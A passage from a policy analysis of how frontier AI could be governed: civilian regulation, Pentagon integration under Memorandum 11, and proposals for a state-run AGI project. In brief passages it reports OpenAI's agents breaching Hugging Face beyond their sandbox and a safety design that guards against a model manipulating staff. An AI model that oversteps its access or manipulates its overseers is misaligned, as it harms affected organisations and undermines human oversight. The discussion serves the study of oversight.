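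Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a more gradual approach in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He starts with computing power because a regulator often cannot tell what a model will be able to do before training, but can see a very large data centre in advance. The chip supply chain is also concentrated, with only one to three companies at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control.

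His first institution is a domestic regulator. At first, developers would only have to notify it of large training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need permission, as companies do for rocket launches. To catch undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late response may mean the chip is running something its owner has not reported. The regulator could also refuse to authorise a release unless independent tests showed that the model was acceptably safe.

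An International AI Agency would then do for these national regimes roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. It would set common standards, inspect companies and data centres, and help member states share in the benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips, which would give them a strong reason to join.

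The fourth institution, the US-led allied partnership, would carry out frontier training itself. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. But it fits poorly with the other three institutions, because a government that helps run the main frontier project would be inspecting its own work rather than a private developer's. The international agency would have to be strong enough to inspect a project led by its most powerful member.

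The scheme also depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power, as Belfield acknowledges. Pyzyk doubts that chips will remain a good means of control below the frontier, as open-weight models spread and people learn to run them more efficiently. He would have Washington strengthen CAISI and write standards for how AI agents interact. That might give the United States lasting influence, but such standards would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous agent.

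Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is the least developed of these plans. He wants the G20 to agree on it at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. As IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes it, humans would still be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check how companies manage risks, and the public would benefit. The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards first. But few people know what form the Compact will take, and it needs American and Chinese approval, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of reporting by Politico.

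The G20's record suggests that any agreement will be non-binding, as its 2019 AI principles were (Turobov, 2025, *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*). Forkast reports that in September 2026 all G20 members endorsed further principles, which advise against creating new regulators just for AI. Britain would be asking the same governments to change that position within about a year.

### Expertise and speed

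The developers' best argument is that they know their models better than any official does, and the EU's small staff does little to weaken it. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the whole AI Office at about 145 people and reports that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150. Hiring is slow, largely because AI companies pay more than the EU does. Virkkunen has admitted that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

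But Virkkunen also said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover one breach by its own agents. A regulator needs people who can read a developer's safety argument, find the weak step and order a test, but they do not need to be able to build a model. An outsider who missed the hole in OpenAI's web filter might still have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. Thirty-six people can put such questions to a few developers, but probably not to every developer about every model.

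The Commission's speed is a harder problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the Commission will open formal proceedings in December at the earliest. Since the break-in, OpenAI has paused work twice and released at least two new models. The closest precedent is the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year, as Christoph recalls. An order could come sooner than a fine, and could hurt the company more if it took a product off the market.

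The AI Act partly addresses Amodei's worry that legal definitions go out of date. It sets broad duties and leaves the detail to a separate Code of Practice, which officials can update without new legislation. Approval would not necessarily take longer than some developers say they want. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, and a well-staffed regulator could do a good deal of testing in that time.

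### Thierer's objection

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued in June 2026 against government control of AI. He mainly opposes nationalisation, including partial versions such as Sanders's idea of a 50% public stake in large AI companies. Thierer expects officials to pick winners, and companies to focus on pleasing politicians. He thinks the United States would then lose the private dynamism that put it ahead of its rivals. He also fears for free speech, because a government with influence over AI companies could shape their models' output.

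The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. President Carter later put him in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that the only solution was to abolish it.

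Thierer accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a better way to deal with concerns about AI, so some of his argument does not apply to civilian oversight. But he also counts licensing and lengthy reviews among the harms of nationalisation, and in testimony to a House subcommittee he urged Congress to stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. He would presumably oppose both the AI Act and the Sanders bill.

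Several of Pyzyk's best examples, however, involve officials with vague powers, and public law is the usual remedy for those. He complains that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission used the agency's "amorphous" authority to threaten broadcasters over their coverage of the Iran war. A statute could let an AI regulator consider a model's ability to hack networks or help make weapons, forbid it to consider the model's political opinions, and let courts enforce that limit. Even without a statute, the government can interfere. Pyzyk describes the administration trying to control Anthropic through government contracts, "the crudest lever it has". A safety regulator also does not need any particular developer to make a profit, whereas Kahn's airline board had to keep the airlines healthy enough to fly their routes.

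Some risk of capture remains despite this reply, because a frontier regulator depends on developers for knowledge and often for access. The AI Office spent its first year working with them on the Code of Practice, and companies that sign the code can expect fewer information requests. A testing institute that needs an invitation may hesitate to publish a harsh result. The EU's power to demand access offers better protection, if the Commission is willing to use it against American companies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target them, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to add to the tension.

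### The exemption for military use

The largest gap in civilian oversight is the state's own use of AI. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU had little choice about this exemption, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. A developer that sells the same model to hospitals and armies still has to assess its risks. But a version built only for armed forces is exempt, and the more such versions there are, the less of frontier AI the Act covers. Senate Bill 53 has a similar gap for lawful federal activity.

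Legislatures can still control military AI through budgets, committees and separate laws. On 2 June 2026, the day of the White House order, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill covering the Department of Defense, which went to the Armed Services Committee. The Sanders and Casar ban would apply to any "person or entity", and their summary lists no exception for the military. Both are only bills, and for now a civilian regulator may have a say in how a bank uses a frontier model but not in how an army uses one.

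Civilian regulators would also need help from the security agencies to protect the models they supervise. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no developer had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. At the top two levels, where the attacker may be a foreign state, he expects developers to need advice and support from their own country's intelligence agencies. A regulator can order a company to protect its model weights from such an attacker, but most of the people who know how to do that work for those agencies.

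## The case for integration with the military and intelligence agencies

Supporters of integration argue from the state's duty to defend the country. If frontier models are as useful in war as their makers expect, soldiers and intelligence officers should have the best ones before an enemy does. On this view, a developer is a supplier like any other, and decisions about how to fight belong to people who answer to elected leaders.

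The White House's *Fact Sheet* on AI in national security describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through their president to the warfighter. A developer that forbids certain military uses adds someone unelected to that chain. Experts from both parties have argued for years that commanders should stay responsible for how the military uses AI, according to Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. He makes this observation in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment of the administration's policy that he and Nguyen wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

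This is a good reason for companies not to direct operations, but it does not mean they must sell, because a company that turns down a contract is not directing operations.

A supplier's power over a system is harder to defend once soldiers depend on that system. A tank keeps working even if its manufacturer comes to object to a war, but a model that runs on its developer's servers may not. Even if the developer has no objection, a routine update could change how the model answers in the middle of an operation.

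Supporters also argue that developers need help against foreign spies. Even good security engineers cannot intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications to learn what it plans to steal.

Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is acting from a weak position. It is a large customer for a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Nguyen describes integration as partly a way to gain leverage over the companies that built the technology.

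### What Memorandum 11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, is the fullest American statement of this position. President Trump signed it on 5 June, replacing a Biden memorandum of October 2024. It applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems.

It first orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days to rewrite their buying procedures so that they could bring in models from several vendors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had explained the reasoning a month earlier, calling it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Having several suppliers protects the military from outages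 and high prices, and reduces the effect of any one developer's refusal.

The clause on disabling systems changes the developers' position the most. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company is able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that personnel depend on. For military versions of a model, this takes away most of the developer's right to modify or withdraw them. The clause covers the *capability* to interfere, so a developer's promise never to use a kill switch might not be enough. The surest way to comply would be to put a copy of the model on government machines.

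That protection also makes safety problems harder to fix. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a deployed model would need approval before making a material change, and the memorandum sets no deadline for an answer. The memorandum does require AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor and correct them. But in the military's case the government would do this, and it usually knows less than the developer about the model's training.

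The next clause requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule extends to subcontractors, so a developer cannot avoid it by supplying its model inside another company's product. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year where national security requires it, such as for testing or sharing threat intelligence. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

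The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the termination clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is very likely the intention, but none of the listed policies expressly requires a developer to accept all lawful uses. That demand comes from a 9 January order in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A developer with a written limit but no technical means of enforcing it might therefore satisfy the memorandum and still fail to get a contract.

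In return, developers also get help protecting their models. Within 120 days, the agencies were to form partnerships with "willing" companies, through which they could share threat intelligence, attack systems together to find weaknesses, help vet staff and strengthen data-centre security. One particular worry is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. A separate clause creates a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on. Crowell & Moring asks whether taking part will become an informal expectation of doing business with the Pentagon.

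Finally, the memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

### What has followed

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be the latest public one. A classified annex was also due under the memorandum by the same date, but outsiders would not expect to see it.

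The next memorandum in the series, NSPM-12, allows the NSA's director, as National Manager, to issue emergency directives protecting national security systems, according to SecurityWeek. New Pentagon rules on AI-assisted programming took effect in September. Approved AI services must guarantee by contract that they will not use government data to train models for the public, and must let officials audit them, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These terms are ordinary for a powerful customer, and they give the department a view into its suppliers that no civilian regulator in the United States has.

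On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November calls for initial operations by 1 October 2027 and a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

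### The classified agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) and Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup. Oracle joined a few hours later. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes their purpose as "lawful operational use" on networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. According to Breaking Defense, some of the companies were still settling the details, and the Pentagon gave no prices or start dates.

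Anthropic was not on the list, although Claude had already been running on classified networks inside a toolkit from the software company Palantir. The company had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to exclude its products, and Anthropic went to court.

The other companies accepted some version of the all-lawful-uses term, but what they kept varies. OpenAI published part of its contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google has not confirmed its terms, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautions that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from a single anonymous source. With that caveat, the two compare as follows:

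| Term | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No deliberate surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | The model "should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The same "should not be used" wording |
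| Safety filters | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help change them at the government's request |
| Where the model runs | In the cloud only, never on a weapon or other device | Google mentions access through an API, including on its own infrastructure |
| Intelligence agencies | The NSA and similar agencies in the department need a new agreement | Not reported |

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock said that Google's deal lacks even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI appeared to have. He also warned that other, unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract could undermine its assurances.

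OpenAI's terms also seem to conflict with Memorandum 11, which came three months later. OpenAI wants to run and update its own safeguards so that it can check for itself that the military respects its limits, and it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Memorandum 11 tells agencies to remove the ability to modify or withdraw a system, and both of OpenAI's powers look a lot like that ability. The government could approve routine updates in advance, but a new filter that blocked something officers were already doing would test whether OpenAI or the government has the final say. Google's reported terms would cause no such conflict. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a clause denying Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

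Google can still refuse particular projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But once the general-purpose model is on a classified network, the company has much less opportunity to decide case by case which uses to allow.

### How the ties deepen

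Integration usually starts with a fairly small contract. Reuters reported that in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with major laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since one frontier system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, a contract of that size is unlikely to make a developer obedient.

Once a model moves onto a classified network, the developer's ordinary employees cannot see what happens there, so the developer needs people with security clearances. OpenAI's agreement provides for cleared engineers to work alongside the government and for cleared safety researchers to stay involved. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a similar arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic, under which cleared specialists help evaluate commercial models and make them harder to attack. These people can spot misuse or a fault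 that nobody else at the company would see. They also learn things they cannot discuss with most of their colleagues, including those who wrote the safety framework.

When the agencies share threat intelligence with a developer and vet its staff, they see its weak points and can influence, at least informally, whom it trusts. Losing that help would hurt a developer that has built its defences around it.

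Meanwhile the military gets used to the tools. More than 1.3 million people in the War Department used GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, in the first five months. Staff build their work around particular models, and the department says they have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Replacing a supplier would mean rebuilding and retesting many of them.

Integration makes the government and AI developers depend on each other, though not equally. The Pentagon has eight suppliers and can continue without one, while an excluded developer loses its only American military customer. The government would have far less leverage if several leading developers refused the same term together. Excluding even one leading developer also hurts the government. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The NSA's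 reported use of Anthropic's Mythos, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company, made that question more pressing. The one-year waivers in Memorandum 11 would allow this kind of exception.

### Surveillance and the meaning of "lawful"

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties group, objects mainly to what Memorandum 11 removed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC explains that the Biden memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum precautions for agencies. The new memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but offers no comparable framework. It also refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover many non-citizens. OpenAI's contract is better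 on this point because it protects "U.S. persons and nationals".

Horowitz responds that the two memorandums have more in common than the White House's rhetoric suggests, especially on human accountability. Memorandum 11 also ordered a separate governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements, so that policy could bring back some of what EPIC wants restored. Neither point fully answers the objection. Small Wars Journal calls the civil-liberties commitments unusually clear but notes that no dedicated body or reporting duty enforces them. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone could assert in court.

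An all-lawful-uses term protects people only as well as the law does, and American law has a large gap. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can buy commercially available data from brokers and feed it to an AI system. In practice, this can amount to mass surveillance of Americans, which several laws would seem to prohibit. The amount of work involved limited the damage until models could read and connect millions of scattered records. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March closes the gap for its own models, but the reported Google terms do not close it for Google's.

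Supporters of integration can fairly reply that a software company is an odd choice to fix surveillance law, and that Congress could fix it for every supplier at once. Nguyen, who is sympathetic to the memorandum, agrees that the authority to set such limits belongs to Congress and wants lawmakers to write the ban into the annual defence and intelligence bills. Until they do, he writes, it is unsettled whether the laboratory, the executive's own reading of "lawful", the courts or Congress sets the limits. In practice the executive will set them, because its officials decide first and mostly in secret.

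### Autonomous weapons

Pentagon policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, although many people believe it does. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An article in War on the Rocks defends this approach and explains that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is misleading, because even conventional weapons are not constantly supervised after someone fires them, and that what matters is a responsible person's judgement before use. It predicts that autonomy will be critical in a Pacific war in which forces could not rely on their communications.

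OpenAI's contractual limit on weapons is therefore weaker than it sounds. It applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the directive leaves open what level of human judgement is appropriate. OpenAI argues that the contract fixes the policies as they stood at signing, so a later, looser directive would not change the contract's terms. OpenAI's better safeguard is technical, because a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board and OpenAI supplies it only through the cloud. A Google researcher told Nolan that today's large models are in any case too big and slow to run on something like a drone.

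The directive excludes systems that are not themselves weapons, but a model in a data centre can still help choose targets. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update to the disputed definitions. For frontier AI, these definitions may matter more than the rules on drones, because they determine whether anyone has to review a general-purpose model before it starts recommending targets.

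The military expects people to do less of the targeting over time. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April, that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That reply concerns the present, so it is compatible with a doctrine about the future.

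Accountability inside the chain of command can replace limits set by companies only if the department has the people to make it work. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing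 office by two-thirds.

Congress may add firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to stop each system and records of how it selected targets, and would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang considers the bill's passage uncertain. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

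### Staff protest and secrecy

In 2018 Google staff forced the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition, several people resigned, and Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. When news of Google's classified deal leaked in April 2026, nearly 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number later rose to about a thousand. Management went ahead with the deal and told staff that Google was proud to work with the military.

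A former employee who resigned over Maven gave Nolan several reasons for the change. Layoffs have made staff easier to replace, and Google has shut down many of the internal mailing lists where employees used to organise. Google could also argue that most of its rivals had already accepted similar terms. It had also seen what happened to Anthropic, and protest inside a company works best when the company can say no without being punished.

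OpenAI's staff and customers had more success. After dissent inside the company, a boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The surveillance amendment came within days of the original announcement. People who believe in the chain of command may worry that employees and subscribers changed the terms of a military deal, although the amendment only made explicit a limit that, by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon said it already accepted, and no commander lost a power that the department had publicly claimed.

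Protest of this kind depends on employees knowing what their company has signed. One Google DeepMind researcher complained that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly announced it, and that staff could not see or verify how the military would use their work. Some operational secrecy is unavoidable, and democracies usually address it by letting elected representatives see what the public cannot. But according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little even about which weapons have gone through review under Directive 3000.09.

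An executive order of 20 November makes the legislators' job harder. It requires all federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, according to a later Crowell & Moring client alert. They must also follow instructions to withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. If a Senate committee now asks a developer what it has agreed with the Pentagon about Americans' data, the administration will know at once and can tell the company to withhold part of the answer.

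## The case for a closed project run by the state

Under integration, several companies still compete to build frontier models. A closed national project would end that competition by bringing the leading developers, or at least their chips and researchers, into one secret effort.

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" or for nationalisation often disagree about its purpose. Some want to reach the most powerful systems before China does, while others want a project that would be free to stop. A separate group mainly wants to take AI away from its owners and has little interest in secrecy.

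### Winning a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) project by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. Aschenbrenner expects it to lead quickly to superintelligence. He argues against leaving superintelligence to a startup, which he compares to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb, because he thinks superintelligence would be the most powerful military weapon in the world.

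He argues that no private company can keep Chinese spies out without the intelligence agencies, and that this alone makes a government project necessary. He also trusts the government's chain of command more than the special boards of AI companies, because the government has courts, laws and generals who can refuse illegal orders, while the boards failed their first test.

Aschenbrenner thinks the developers, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect literal nationalisation. Developers would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would supply trillions of dollars. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. Companies would pursue civilian uses once the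 initial danger had passed. Aschenbrenner would rather not repeat the secrecy of the original Manhattan Project, which even Congress and the vice-president did not know about, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a forecast, and so far it is half right. Washington has become about as involved as he expected, but Memorandum 11 directs agencies to buy from several developers. Integration gives the government much of what he wants, including help against spies and military command over military uses. His case for a single project therefore rests mostly on his other claim, that competing companies would race through the most dangerous period when they ought to slow down.

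The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, made a similar idea its top recommendation in November 2024. As quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", which gives a programme first priority for defence supplies. These measures look more like military integration with a much larger budget, since they would not merge any companies or close off their work.

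### A project that could afford to stop

Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause partly because its rivals might not pause too. A single national project would have no domestic rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) identifies this lack of domestic rivals as a key advantage in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, though she takes no position on whether centralising is wise. The project could set one list of thresholds for stopping work, and no domestic company could gain by being less careful and ignoring them.

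Her design starts with computing power. The government might use its emergency powers over industry to claim so much of it that nobody else could train a frontier model, though private developers could continue to exist. The project's data centres would be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) but would not all have to be on one site.

Each model would then have to pass a series of checkpoints. Before training began, the technical team would present a safety case to a board, which could approve it only by a supermajority. The team would need fresh approval after pretraining, before anyone in the project used the model for research, and before the model gained access to any new systems or data. Between checkpoints, staff would report at regular intervals, after every large increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. The thresholds for reporting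 would be well below those for stopping, to leave a margin.

Even a junior engineer could halt a training run by going to one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A written justification might be due within the hour, and a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same person, because an air-gapped data centre cannot have a remote switch. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks the risk may be worth taking if a model could become uncontrollable within hours.

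The board would be civilian-led and made up of technical experts. Her closest precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its members, up to five with no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. That body can only make recommendations, whereas hers would need an act of Congress giving it the power to forbid a training run. It would rule on technical safety and leave strategic uses of the model to the rest of the government, so the right to set permitted uses would stay largely with the executive.

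Hastings-Woodhouse expects this system to produce real pauses, since nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's. Such pauses are hard to reconcile with the commission's goal of beating China. If Congress had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on that goal, the board would be under enormous pressure to approve the next run. She tries to limit that pressure by having separate people track China's progress, because those who build the models might exaggerate the threat. She also wants a plan ready for telling China about a pause and proposing a treaty. But her approach depends on a president who accepts the board's veto, and President Trump has rejected even a slowdown.

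A licensing regulator of the kind Belfield proposes could also impose one set of thresholds, without merging the developers. The safety argument for a single project therefore depends on showing that regulation would fail. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow, because he expects the crucial year to be more like fighting a war than setting standards. If development is more gradual than he expects, much of the case for merging the developers no longer applies.

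### Taking AI from its owners

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for public control because he distrusts the people who have control now. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He points to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill 50 people, which is not quite fair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal, and California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. His complaint that a developer is helping to write the terms of its own supervision does not depend on that reading.

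Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He replied on 2 November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

But Ackerman also objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, and the powers in that Act belong to the president. The current administration would therefore get the companies before the public could do what he hopes with them. Two articles in the socialist magazine Jacobin had raised related worries about public ownership in July. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a publicly owned technology. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects public ownership altogether, arguing that AI is a tool for cheapening labour whoever owns it.

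The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would nationalise under narrower conditions, which they set out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They hope that public models could serve democratic values instead of profits, and they have in mind something like a public utility. A utility can hardly answer to the public if its work is secret, so this group offers the least support for a closed project, even though it uses the word "nationalise" most freely.

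### Why gradual control is more likely

Around the beginning of March 2026, during the dispute over military use of Claude, Sam Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. The podcast host Casey Newton took him to mean that he did not want the government to step in, at least for now.

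The researchers Cheng and Katzke had explained in 2024 why a takeover was unlikely. American officials generally credit private competition for the country's lead and would fear losing it. The companies involved are also among the largest in the world, and Google's AI work, for example, is so tightly bound up with the rest of its business that the government could not easily remove it. Most importantly, they argued, the government could meet its security needs without owning anything. It could adopt one measure after another as its worries grew. They list 13 groups of such measures, each running from mild to severe. These are some of them:

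| Area | Milder lever | More severe lever |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Live data on usage and incidents | Officials stationed permanently inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Government approval or appointment of executives |
| Training | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a certain size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | The government as sole distributor |
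| Computing power | A register of chips | State ownership of the largest clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government assignment of researchers, in effect conscription |
| Research | Classification of some results | State ownership of the intellectual property |
| Shares | A minority stake | A full buyout |

Most of what the US government did in 2026 was on the milder side, including the voluntary testing of models and the use of cleared engineers. But it has also influenced who runs a company, and it needed no shares or statute to do so. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. He was back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

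Officials who feared that superintelligence was a year away might not care much about legal or commercial obstacles, and could probably overcome most of them. Cheng and Katzke do not rule out a full takeover. They also disagree with Aschenbrenner less than they seem to. They present his project as full nationalisation, but he expects contracts and a joint venture, which are also on their list of levers. A government that used most of the severe levers at once would have a closed, state-controlled project, even if the companies' shares were still publicly traded.

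### What American law allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Its main powers are in Title I, which Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). The government can put its orders ahead of everyone else's, and agencies do this routinely. It can also make a company accept a contract and allocate materials, services and facilities. A state monopoly on computing power would need the allocation authority, which presidents have barely used since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminium and copper. It is unclear how broadly the courts would let the government use it.

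The question became urgent in February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein thinks a lot depends on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. Claude without its contractual limits could be either, because the model is the same but Anthropic offers nobody those terms. He thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government in that case. A retrained Claude with its safeguards removed looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government demand one. A national project would go further than either demand, because it would redirect a company's whole research programme.

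A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour.

The Act has important limits for a national project. Its priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, so the government could use it to make a developer do the work but not to keep engineers from quitting. Title I also does not transfer ownership, so the power Ackerman relies on would not achieve the confiscation he describes.

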